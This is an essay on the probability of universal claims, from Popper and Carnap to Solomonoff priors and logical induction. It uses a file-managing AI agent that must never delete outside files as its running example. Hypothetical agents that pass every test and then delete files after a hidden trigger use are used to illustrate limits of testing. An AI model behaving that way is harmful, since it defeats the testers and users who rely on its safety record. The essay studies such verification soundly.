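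A defender of Popper could reply that independence was never meant to apply to artificial claims of this kind. The instances "if this is use 1, it ends in a deletion" are obviously connected, since only one use can be use 1. That reply seems reasonable, but it means that independence holds for some universal claims and fails for others. Popper would then need a reason other than the claim's form to think that independence holds for the claim in question.

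Software provides a more direct objection. The tiny guard with two ReLU units outputs at most 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1. This is a mathematical truth, so Popper's argument, which concerns claims that could have been false, doesn't apply to it. But suppose a user doesn't know which program is stored on their computer and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is that guard. The user must then give a probability of at least 10% to the claim that the stored program never outputs more than 0.5 on those inputs. The finite contents of the disk determine the program's output in infinitely many cases, so those cases can't be independent. A follower of Popper can still argue that the claim about the physical machine has probability zero, since it requires the hardware to run the program correctly for ever.

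Philosophers have argued about Popper's conclusion for decades. In his 1973 paper *Must the Logical Probability of Laws Be Zero?*, Colin Howson answered that it need not be. In *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, Contessa identified three assumptions in Popper's main argument and challenged the general validity of two of them.

Rowbottom's *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) replied to Contessa in the same issue of the journal. Rowbottom argued that Popper was attacking the idea that a theory's degree of confirmation is its logical probability, not Bayesian reasoning as such. He also held that the argument does not depend on an infinite universe, and he offered a more modest version, with an example from Newtonian mechanics, in which only some universal laws have probability zero on any finite evidence. This version is easier to defend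 but threatens the developer much less, because the developer can accept that some universal claims have probability zero and ask why the one about the file agent should be among them.

### Exchangeable uses and a failure rate of exactly zero

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a weaker assumption, exchangeability, that can replace independence. Trials are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on their order, so that "success, success, failure" is as probable as "failure, success, success". Independent trials with a known success rate are exchangeable. Laplace's trials are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because the first use succeeds with probability 1/2, while after one success the second succeeds with probability 2/3.

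De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures behaves as if somebody first picked a success rate θ from some probability distribution μ and then ran independent trials at that rate. Hence

P(first n uses succeed) = ∫ θⁿ dμ(θ).

As n grows, θⁿ shrinks to zero for every θ below 1, but stays at 1 when θ is exactly 1. Since θⁿ is never greater than 1, a standard theorem allows us to take the limit inside the integral. All that remains is the probability that μ places on the single value 1:

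P(all uses succeed) = μ({1}).

The prior probability of the universal claim is the probability assigned to a failure rate of exactly zero. For example, if a prior assigns 20% probability to an agent never failing and 80% to it failing in 1% of uses, the probability that the first n uses succeed is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ. This is about 0.239 for n = 300 and 0.20003 for n = 1,000, and it approaches 0.2 as n increases.

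De Finetti's result shows where the zeros came from. Popper put all the probability on one rate below 1. Laplace spread it evenly, which gives no probability to any single value, including 1. The same is true of every smooth curve, even one whose average failure rate is one in a trillion. A person who describes their uncertainty with such a curve has assumed, not calculated, that the agent would eventually fail if people used it forever.

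Zabell gives a simpler, finite version. If N uses are exchangeable, they behave like draws from a bag with an unknown number of successes, and the prior for the universal claim is the probability one gives to the bag with N successes. Broad gave every possible bag the same probability, which makes that prior 1/(N + 1), but no theorem required him to. The developer may have good reason to give the bag without failures a higher probability than the others, because a working permission check blocks every outside deletion, not just most of them.

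Even a failure rate of exactly zero does not quite establish the universal claim about contexts. It means that the contexts leading to failure have total probability zero in actual use, but an attacker might still be able to construct one. Broad (1944) made a related point while discussing the philosopher G. H. von Wright. Suppose a large bag of N counters contains m that are not white, and someone draws kN times, putting the counter back each time. The chance of never drawing one of the m is about e^(−km). So if a single context makes the agent delete an outside file, and a tester runs as many random tests as there are contexts, the chance of missing it is still about 37%. If an infinite domain has only finitely many exceptions, even endless testing may never find them.

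### When the chance of failure keeps falling

Popper's argument also assumes that the chance of success is the same in every use. Suppose that the uses are independent, as he wanted, but that use i fails with its own probability qᵢ, which is always below 1. The chance that no use ever fails is the infinite product

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

This product is positive exactly when the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite.

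The proof starts from the fact that 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), so the product of the first n factors is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n failure probabilities. If that sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the failure probabilities after some point add up to less than 1/2. By the union bound, the chance of any failure after that point is less than 1/2, so the chance of none is more than 1/2. The chance of no failure before that point is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive factors. The full product is these two chances multiplied together, so it is positive.

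Three patterns show how much the speed of the decline matters:

| Failure probability of use i | No failure in the first million uses | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 every time | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1/(i + 1) | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1/(i + 1)² | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle row is equivalent to Laplace's rule, which gives the next use a probability of 1/(i + 1) of failing after i − 1 successes. The uses are not independent under this rule, but the finite-sum test still works if qᵢ stands for the probability that use i fails given that no earlier use has. Each success makes us more confident about the next use, but the failure probabilities shrink too slowly for their sum, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, to be finite, so the universal claim still has prior probability zero.

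A failure probability might really fall over time if the developer keeps improving the agent. Suppose users run the agent a million times a year, and in the first year each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If a new version each year halves that probability, the expected number of failures over all time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the chance that there is never a failure is about e^(−2), or 14%. If the probability instead falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its first value in the following years, and so on, the expected number of failures is infinite and the chance of never failing is zero. The failure probability approaches zero in both cases, but only in the first does the agent have any chance of never failing. Even then, the claim is about a long series of different versions, so it doesn't help someone who wants to certify today's version.

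### Carnap's reply about the next instance

Carnap accepted that universal claims have prior probability zero but denied that this mattered. He imagined asking an engineer why they trust the physical laws behind the design of a bridge, and being told that the laws are very reliable. Carnap thought the engineer means that this bridge will not be an exception to the laws, or perhaps that no bridge engineers build in the next thousand years will be, rather than that there is no exception in a "billion of billions" of instances throughout space and time.

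He therefore proposed to measure a law's reliability by its instance confirmation, the probability that one new individual will obey it. In the one-property case this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 as successes accumulate and does not depend on the size of the domain. Carnap added that we don't need laws for prediction. Someone who has seen many white swans and no others can expect the next swan to be white without an opinion on whether all swans are. Broad had similarly conceded in 1918 that counting cases could support predictions about the next few.

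The reply works for a single user. After the file agent passes a million tests, it has a 99.9999% chance of completing its next use without losing a file, and a user who plans to run it a thousand times has a 99.9% chance of never losing one. But a developer with a million such users is responsible for a billion uses, and the chance that all of them succeed is only 0.1%. The agent would have to pass about 99 billion tests to raise that chance to 99%.

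Carnap's own example has the same problem. He treated confidence about one bridge as if it also covered a thousand years of bridges, which his own measure doesn't support. If engineers build ten times as many bridges in the next thousand years as they have built so far, the formula gives only a 9% chance that none of them will be an exception, even if there has never been one before.

Few engineers would accept the 9%, and the developer needn't accept the 0.001 either, because both figures come from a prior that assigns probability zero to a law without exceptions or an agent that never fails. If the developer thinks there is even a 1% chance that the agent's permission check blocks every outside deletion, the chance of a billion successes was at least 1% before the first test, and a million passes can only have raised it.

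## Priors that allow a universal claim to be confirmed

How far a million passes raise that 1% depends on how the developer spreads the other 99%. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys laid the groundwork for the calculation in three papers between 1919 and 1923. They were answering Broad, whose example of a bag of counters implied that a law could hardly ever become probable. Jeffreys later called that result "preposterous", because it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples. The remedy, as Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) describe it in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, was to give the law itself a positive prior probability that stays the same however many cases the law covers. For the file agent, this means giving a failure rate of exactly zero its own positive probability, called a point mass.

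### A point mass on a failure rate of zero

Suppose the developer gives probability w to "the agent never fails" and spreads the remaining 1 − w evenly over all failure rates between 0 and 1. If the agent never fails, n passes in a row are certain. If its failure rate is one of the others, n passes have probability 1/(n + 1), by Laplace's integral. Bayes' rule then gives

P(never fails, given n passes) = w / (w + (1 − w)/(n + 1)).

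The odds form is simpler, because n passes just multiply the odds by n + 1:

| Passes | w = 0.5 | w = 0.01 | w = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.505 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 1 million | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

For small w, it takes about 1/w passes to reach even odds and about 99/w to reach 99%.

If the universal claim has a fixed prior, the number of possible cases hardly matters. On Broad's assumptions, passing a million random tests left the claim that no context leads to a failure with a probability of about 10^−4,999,994. If the developer gives that claim a prior of 1% and spreads the other 99% as Broad did, the same tests raise its probability to 0.9999.

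Predictions about future uses also change. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) works through the case w = 0.5, where the chance that the next use fails after n passes is 1/(n + 2)². This is the probability that the agent is fallible, 1/(n + 2), multiplied by the probability that a fallible agent fails on the next use, which is also 1/(n + 2) by Laplace's rule. After a million passes, the chance of failure on the next use is about 10⁻¹², compared with 10⁻⁶ under Laplace's rule alone. The chance that the next billion uses all succeed is 0.999999, compared with 0.001 under Laplace's rule.

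These effects are so large partly because, under a uniform prior over failure rates, a fallible agent is likely to fail early. But a million passes would hardly distinguish an infallible agent from one that fails once in a trillion uses.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published the formula in a 1932 note and pointed out that the probability approaches 1 as n grows, however small w is. His two examples of claims that deserve a positive w were Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. For the second, he wrote, we have very large samples without an exception. Haldane presented the note in Cambridge in December 1931, and within weeks Harold Urey and colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01. Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium. Chemists had missed it because they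 weighed hydrogen in bulk, and so few heavy atoms barely change the average. Their tests therefore did not meet the formula's assumption that every test would reveal a failure if there were one.

### Hintikka's system

In *A Two-Dimensional Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1966), the logician Jaakko Hintikka presented a system that gives positive probability to many generalizations at once. Like Carnap, he sorted individuals into basic kinds. But he first assigned probabilities to hypotheses about which kinds exist, then applied a rule like Carnap's within each hypothesis.

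For the file agent, let the two kinds be clean uses and deletions. The three hypotheses are that only clean uses ever occur, that only deletions ever occur, and that both occur. Hintikka's system has two parameters. The first, λ, comes from Carnap and controls how slowly predictions follow the observed frequencies. With two kinds, λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. The second, α, controls the prior probability of generalizations, which is lower when α is larger. The prior for each hypothesis is proportional to the probability, under Carnap's rule, that α imaginary uses would all be of the kinds it permits. Under Laplace's rule, this probability is 1/(α + 1) for "only clean uses" and 1 for "both", which permits every use.

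One clean use refutes "only deletions". After n clean uses, the odds of "only clean uses" against "both" are therefore (n + 1) to (α + 1), so

P(only clean uses ever occur) = (n + 1)/(n + α + 2).

With α = 0 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same as a point mass with w = 0.5. With α equal to a million, the agent needs about a million clean uses to reach a probability of one half. As α grows without limit, the probability shrinks to zero for every n, and Hintikka's system becomes Carnap's, which is therefore its most sceptical case.

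Hintikka's approach also removes an odd consequence of Carnap's postulate, that deleted documents are no more evidence of danger to photos than clean uses are. Suppose each use either is clean, deletes a document or deletes a photo. The outcomes that ever occur can then form any of seven combinations. Suppose these combinations are equally probable at the start, with all proportions equally likely within each. After 1,000 clean uses, the chance that the next use deletes a photo is about one in a million. After 500 clean uses and 500 deleted documents, it is about two in a million. Carnap's rule with λ = 3 gives one in 1,003 in both cases.

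### Attempts to repair Carnap's rule

Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, kept Carnap's rule but let λ change as evidence arrives. In that rule, λ works like a number of imaginary observations that real ones have to outweigh. With two kinds of use, the chance of a deletion after k clean uses is

(λ/2)/(k + λ).

If λ is fixed, the chance of a deletion falls roughly as 1/k, too slowly for an endless clean run to have a positive probability. Holm's correction rule reduces λ by a fixed fraction after each observation that continues a uniform run, so the chance of a deletion falls fast enough to give an endless clean run a positive probability. For example, if λ starts at 2 and falls by a tenth after every clean use, that probability is about 11%.

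Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, explains that the rule's updating isn't Bayesian and that the result depends on how the evidence is reported. A thousand clean uses reported one at a time reduce λ a thousand times, but reported together they reduce it only once. The rule also gives an endless clean run a positive probability, while on the ordinary view of truth the sentence "all uses are clean" still has probability zero. Holm removes this difference by adopting a constructive view of truth, on which a claim is true only if somebody could verify it. The sentence then means that its instances could be observed one after another, and it gets the same probability as the run.

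This is a lot to accept, and it does not really avoid a positive prior, because Holm has moved the assumption from the prior into the updating rule. If a rule gives a probability for the next use after every possible history, multiplying those probabilities gives a probability for every whole sequence. A Bayesian could adopt the sequence probabilities as a prior, with 11% on the endless clean run, and make exactly the same predictions when the reports come one at a time.

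Another repair works only for laws with a condition, such as "all ravens are black". It assumes that a substantial part of the domain consists of non-ravens, which all satisfy the law and so count as favourable instances. For a law that excludes one kind of individual, Carnap's formula gives a probability roughly equal to the share of the domain already known to satisfy the law. If half of an infinite domain consists of non-ravens, the law's probability is therefore about one half. The corresponding claim about the file agent is that whenever it deletes a file, the file is inside the workspace. Uses in which the agent deletes nothing would then make this claim probable without testing it.

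### Weighting hypotheses by the length of a program

Rival laws can't all have the same positive prior, as Jeffreys argued in 1931, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008). If there were infinitely many of them, their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Wrinch and Jeffreys thought that simpler laws should have higher priors. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff made this idea precise by measuring simplicity with computer programs.

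If the bits of a program for a universal computer, one that can run any program, are chosen by tossing a coin, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L. The prior for a hypothesis is then roughly 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates its predictions. The priors add up to at most 1 provided that no valid program is the beginning of another. "Clean for ever" might take 10 bits, for a prior of about one in a thousand. "Clean until use 738,291, then delete the thesis" needs about 20 more bits to specify the number, so its prior is about a million times smaller.

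Hutter claims that this prior can confirm universal hypotheses. His argument starts from the point mass on a failure rate of zero. Other exact rates should get one too, such as 1/2 for a fair coin or 1/6 for a die, and it is natural to extend this to every rate that a program can compute. If some computable hypothesis implies that the agent never fails, the universal claim starts with a probability above zero. If that hypothesis is true, the probability approaches 1 as the agent passes more tests.

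Hutter also proves a limit on the predictions' total error. The prior gives the entire clean run a probability of at least 2^−K, so the probabilities it assigns to failures that never happen add up to at most K × ln 2 over the endless run, or about 7 for a 10-bit hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that Solomonoff may have solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

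The result is much less useful to somebody with a fixed number of tests. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the probability of a true law approaches 1 more slowly than any computable rate, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The program "clean until use 10^(10^10), then delete the thesis" is only slightly longer than "clean for ever", and nobody could run enough tests to eliminate it.

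The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which a one-bit program means "delete the thesis on use 1,000,001". Any two universal languages can translate each other's programs, so their values of K differ by at most the length of a translator. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) therefore describes K as nearly independent of the language. But a 100-bit translator can change a prior by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Enough evidence will outweigh any such factor, but the developer may never have that much. A sensible person would use a language that nobody had designed with the thesis in mind, but there are many such languages, and they give different priors.

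The prior also can't be calculated exactly. Finding the shortest program for a hypothesis means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can do this because of the halting problem. Hutter calls this the major drawback of Kolmogorov complexity and recommends approximations such as file compression. The length of a compressed file puts an upper limit on a hypothesis's complexity, but the true complexity may be much lower. A developer could therefore find a lower limit for the prior of "clean for ever" but would not know how close it was to the true value.

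### When a favourable case lowers the probability

Leike and Hutter also found that Solomonoff's prior breaks a rule that many philosophers have found obvious. Nicod's criterion, named after the French philosopher Jean Nicod, holds that seeing a black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. Their counterexample carries over to the file agent. Consider the claim that everything the agent deletes is inside its workspace, and suppose there are only three hypotheses:

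- The agent never deletes anything (probability 1/2).
- It deletes a file inside the workspace in every use (1/4).
- It deletes a file inside the workspace in its first use and files outside the workspace ever after (1/4).

The claim is true under the first two hypotheses, so its probability is 75%. The agent then deletes a file inside the workspace, which is permissible and a favourable instance of the claim. But the deletion also shows that the agent is of a type that deletes things, which refutes the first hypothesis. The other two hypotheses are now equally probable, so the claim's probability falls to 50%.

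The effect needs evidence with more detail than "pass" or "failure". If a claim guarantees that a test will be passed, then

P(claim, given a pass) = P(claim)/P(pass),

which can't be less than P(claim). A developer who records only passes and failures will therefore never see a pass lower the probability. A developer who reads the logs might, and should be glad of the extra information.

Under Solomonoff's original prior, a law's probability can fall even when the record contains only passes, because some programs get stuck in a loop and stop producing output. Leike and Hutter count a stuck program as complying with the law, since it never produces an exception. Each new observation rules out the programs that got stuck just before it, which removes their contribution to the law's probability. Leike and Hutter prove that if a computable sequence obeys the law, the law's probability falls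 infinitely often as the sequence is observed, although it still approaches 1. If the prior is rescaled to give stuck programs no weight, the probability falls only finitely often.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is wrong, not the prior. They cite an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times more likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the law that all ravens are black is false. The example uses only Bayes' rule, not a Solomonoff prior, so their conclusion seems right. Whether a favourable case supports a law depends on the rival hypotheses.

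### Whether a positive prior begs the question

Holm's dissertation states a more basic objection from sceptics about induction. We may feel that a world without any uniformity is unlikely, but using that feeling to justify inductive inference begs the question. A point mass looks like an obvious case of this, because the developer assigns some probability to the claim that the agent never fails before any testing, then reports that the tests support that claim.

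The objection succeeds against anyone who offers the point mass as an answer to Hume, because a prior can't prove that the future will resemble the past. But it gives no reason to prefer a prior of zero, which is the stronger assumption because no number of passed tests could raise it. A developer who starts at one in a million can still revise that probability up or down.

Hutter adds that after one failure the point mass no longer affects the developer's predictions, which are exactly those of somebody who used Laplace's uniform prior from the beginning. The risk comes earlier, during the clean run. If w was 0.5 and the agent fails after a million passes, the developer had given that failure a probability of 10⁻¹² and may have stopped making backups.

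A point mass can also come from knowledge of a mechanism. Haldane's note gives the example of *Primula sinensis*, a plant with twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes on different chromosomes recombine in exactly half of the offspring on average, while two genes on the same chromosome recombine less often. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12, so Haldane put a point mass of 11/12 on a rate of exactly one half. He then showed that evidence could still count strongly against that exact rate, since its probability would fall from 92% to 2.8% if 160 of 400 seedlings had recombined.

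The argument against setting w to zero doesn't determine which positive number the developer should choose, and the table above shows how much depends on the choice. Jeffreys often used one half, and described equal probabilities as a formal way of saying we do not know whether a hypothesis is true. But ignorance can't justify one half for every exact hypothesis, because "the agent never fails", "it fails in exactly 1% of uses" and "it fails in exactly 2% of uses" exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. To defend a w of 0.5 against somebody who proposes one in a million, the developer needs facts about how the agent works, or a record of how often similar claims have turned out to be true.

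## Probabilities for claims about a program whose code is known

The developer already has a full description of the agent, which consists of the model's weights and a short program, the decoder, that turns the model's scores into tokens. If the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, the weights and the decoder determine the agent's command in every context. Whether any context leads to an outside deletion is then a mathematical question, like whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime.

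This makes it hard to see what a prior of 1% could mean. Let W be a full description of the weights and decoder, and C the claim that no context leads to an outside deletion. Because the model reads at most a million tokens, W entails either C or its negation. The axioms of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that entails it, so someone who is certain of W must give C a probability of either 1 or 0. The developer doesn't know which, and nobody has the time to try every context. The developer's uncertainty is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a mathematical question that known facts settle but nobody has worked out.

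### Learning by calculation

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with Bayesian theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, proposed that the axioms of probability should apply only to what a person has worked out, so a statement counts as possible for them until they know it is false. Someone who hasn't computed the digit can then give each of the ten values a probability of 1/10 and revise those probabilities after computing it, as they would after making an observation.

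Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 how to do this while keeping the ordinary axioms. He treated "W entails C" as a separate sentence that a person can be uncertain about, and added a rule that anyone certain of both W and "W entails C" must be certain of C. He wanted to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. In 1915 Einstein learned that general relativity entails this drift, and learning this could raise the theory's probability even though the drift was already known.

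Garber's approach makes a prior of 1% for C legitimate, but it would do the same for 99%.

### Gaifman's condition

The scripts that the agent writes are harder to deal with than its model. If a script may loop for ever, the claim that it never deletes an outside file has infinitely many instances, one for each step. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman studied probabilities that satisfy the condition

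P(A(n) for every n) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A(1) and A(2) and … and A(n)).

Popper's argument used the same limit. Without the condition, a person could be sure of each instance and still suspect an exception somewhere.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, showed that this condition is what allows instances to confirm a universal statement. Suppose the universal statement has a prior of a, which is above zero. By the same rule as for passed tests, its probability after its first n instances all turn out true is

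a / P(first n instances).

Once the first n instances have been verified, the probability of the universal statement is its prior probability, a, divided by the prior probability of those n instances. Under Gaifman's condition, the denominator shrinks to a as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1 if a is above 0. Without the condition, the ratio can level off below 1. For example, if a is 0.1 and the denominator never falls below 0.4, the probability of the universal statement never rises above 25%.

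The prior also has to satisfy the Cournot condition, which is roughly that every statement that could be true has a positive probability. Hutter and colleagues proved that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model exactly when it satisfies both conditions. A separating model is roughly a possible world where the language has enough names to tell different functions apart. Hutter and colleagues also proved that such priors exist if the language has countably many symbols. To build one, we could list the statements that have a separating model, pick one such model for each, and give these models weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But no algorithm can produce that list.

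Gaifman's condition is too strong for arithmetic. One example is the script that deletes the thesis if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, then for each step a finite calculation proves that the script deletes nothing at that step. Anyone who obeys the probability axioms and accepts the axioms of arithmetic must therefore give probability 1 to each of these claims and to every finite set of them. By Gaifman's condition, they must also give probability 1 to the claim that the script never deletes the thesis, even before running it.

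### What a computable method has to give up

A method that runs on a computer has to assign probabilities before its calculations finish and revise them as results come in. In July 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback to a property we might want such a method to have: whenever a script is safe, the probability of that claim rises towards 1 as the method checks more steps. MIRI announced their paper in *New report* (2014).

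A Π₁ statement says that every n has some property that a finite calculation can check, as in "at every step, the script deletes nothing outside the workspace". A Π₂ statement says that for every n there is an m with some checkable property, as in "for every request, there is a step at which the script answers it". According to MIRI's abstract, a computable method that satisfies some plausible coherence conditions and converges to certainty about true Π₁ statements must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ statements.

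We can see why by supposing that the method's probability for every true Π₂ statement settles at 5% or more. The probability of every false one approaches 0. For example, if a script never answers request 17, then "at every step, request 17 is still unanswered" is a true Π₁ statement, so its probability approaches 1, and the probability that the script answers every request approaches 0. An algorithm could therefore guess "true" while a statement's current probability is above 2.5% and "false" otherwise, and its guess would change only finitely many times before settling on the right answer. But a standard extension of Turing's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for all Π₂ statements, so the probabilities of true ones can't have a floor of 5% or any other positive number.

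The method also has to violate Gaifman's condition. It can verify that the script answered any particular request, so for every n, the claim that the script answers the first n requests ends up with probability 1. The claim that it answers all requests can still end up with a probability close to 0. A developer who cares only about deletions might accept this, because the method would be right in the long run about every safe script, even though it would give too low a probability that some scripts ever finish their work.

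### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a method that instead gives up certainty about some true Π₁ statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, explains the method through a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the method gives the sentence a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell shares at 50 cents. The traders are computer programs, and the method is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits.

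Suppose a script never deletes an outside file, but the axioms neither prove nor refute this. If the price of a share in the claim fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on. The total cost would stay below $1, but the axioms would never rule out a $1 payout on each share, so the possible profit would have no limit. The price must therefore settle above zero. It must also settle below $1, because a trader could otherwise make the same kind of profit by selling shares as the price approached $1.

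*Logical Induction* adds a lower bound on the final price of a constant times 2^−K, where K is the sentence's Kolmogorov complexity, as in Solomonoff's prior. The method never becomes certain that the script is safe, however many steps it checks.

Logical inductors can still learn from patterns before any proof is found. Suppose the agent produces a series of scripts from one template, and each script is provably safe but the proofs keep getting longer. A trader that bets on the pattern could make money from any share priced well below $1, so the prices must approach $1 before the proofs are found. This is a formal version of judging a claim by how similar claims turned out.

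These guarantees all concern the long run, with no deadline. The claim C about the model's million-token contexts is decidable, so its price will eventually reach $0 or $1, but that may happen no sooner than an exhaustive search would settle C, and such a search is infeasible. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is also far too slow to use.

Simpler methods treat each newly proved theorem as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. The forum post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes how someone could exploit this by choosing which theorems to prove. Learning that A implies B can lower the probability of A but never raise it. If the developer gives C a probability of 50% and an apparently unrelated statement B 80%, a proof that C implies B lowers C to 44%. If a method of this kind is computable and meets some coherence conditions, a suitable selection of true theorems can repeatedly push a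 statement's probability up or down. A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, constructs a prior that prevents this by treating true sentences as if they arrived in a random order. Because any undecided sentence could come next, its probability stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling, whatever the order of the proofs. The floor may be very low, so a biased selection of theorems can still mislead people badly.

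### Why mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture

Nobody had proved Goldbach's conjecture by late September 2026, according to *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (央广网, 2026), an article on China National Radio's website. The article reported only a machine-checked proof of a weaker statement, which replaces the two primes with two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* (2014). The Gridbach computing project claims to be extending that record.

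The number of cases can't be the main reason for confidence, because other patterns have held for as many cases and then failed. For example, li(x), a standard estimate of the number of primes below x, is too high for every x up to 10¹⁹. But plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an unsigned fact check, cites a proof that the true count overtakes the estimate near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. After 10¹⁹ passes, someone who had given "the estimate is always too high" a prior of 1% and spread the rest evenly over all failure rates would put the odds in favor of this false claim at about 10¹⁷ to one.

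What separates Goldbach's conjecture from this pattern is an estimate of how likely an exception is. Around a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime. There are about N/2 ways to split N into two numbers. If each of the two is prime with chance 1/ln N, independently, we should expect about N/(2(ln N)²) splits into two primes. The chance that there are none is then about e raised to minus that number:

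| Even number N | Estimated prime pairs | Actual prime pairs | Estimated chance of no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 127 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1 million | 2,620 | 5,402 | 10^−1,138 |
| 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | unknown | 10^(−4.7 × 10¹⁴) |

The chance of an exception falls so fast that its sum over all larger even numbers is finite. That sum is only about 2,000 times the last figure in the table, which barely changes such a large exponent. On this estimate, the expected number of exceptions above 4 × 10¹⁸ is far smaller than the probabilities that usually arise in science.

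The estimate is about half the true count, mainly because it ignores a connection between the two numbers. If N is even and one of them is odd, the other is odd too, which makes it about twice as likely to be prime. Hardy and Littlewood's more careful formula accounts for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and the other primes. *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the website of Oliveira e Silva's project, starts from this formula.

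Checking cases is useful mostly because it tests this picture of the primes. In 1998, Deshouillers, te Riele and Saouter raised the verified limit from 4 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ in *New Experimental Results Concerning the Goldbach Conjecture*. They also used a heuristic model to predict how much work this would take, and counted the model's accuracy as evidence. For each even number, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recorded the smallest prime that can be added to another prime to give that number, and they used the counts to test several conjectures. Up to 4 × 10¹⁸, that smallest prime was never larger than 9,781, which shows how far each number was from failing, as a simple record of passes would not.

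The argument can still go wrong if the primes have some structure that it leaves out. For example, if we treat n² − 1 as an ordinary number of its size, it is prime with chance about 1/(2 ln n). These chances have an infinite sum, so we would expect infinitely many such primes. There is only one, 3, because n² − 1 factors as (n − 1)(n + 1). Nobody has found a similar reason for large even numbers to have no prime pairs, but a heuristic estimate can't rule one out.

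A proof can settle a conjecture that testing individual cases has left open. Computers had confirmed trillions of cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about primes, without settling it. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis, which researchers had found with the help of AI and nobody had read in full.

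### Heuristic arguments about networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to reason about neural networks the way number theorists reason about primes. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They look for a procedure that estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless someone has supplied an argument that they are connected. Each new argument can revise the estimate.

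The tiny guard from the section on verification shows how this would work. It outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and the operating system allows a deletion only if the output exceeds 0.6. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If we treat the two units as independent, the output exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.17. We then notice that both units receive the same x, so the difference is never more than 0.5, and we correct the estimate to zero.

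For this guard the correction amounts to a proof. In a large network, the known connections would cover only part of the calculation. A heuristic argument treats the rest as typical noise, whereas Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about it in their proofs. The estimate can be much closer to the truth, but can also be too low if the rest contains a connection that nobody noticed.

### Estimating very rare outputs

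In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) turned part of this programme into an experiment. The task is to estimate the probability that a model, given an input drawn from a specified distribution, shows a behaviour that a program can recognise. Random sampling works if the probability is large enough. But if it is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no example, so the tester can't tell 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

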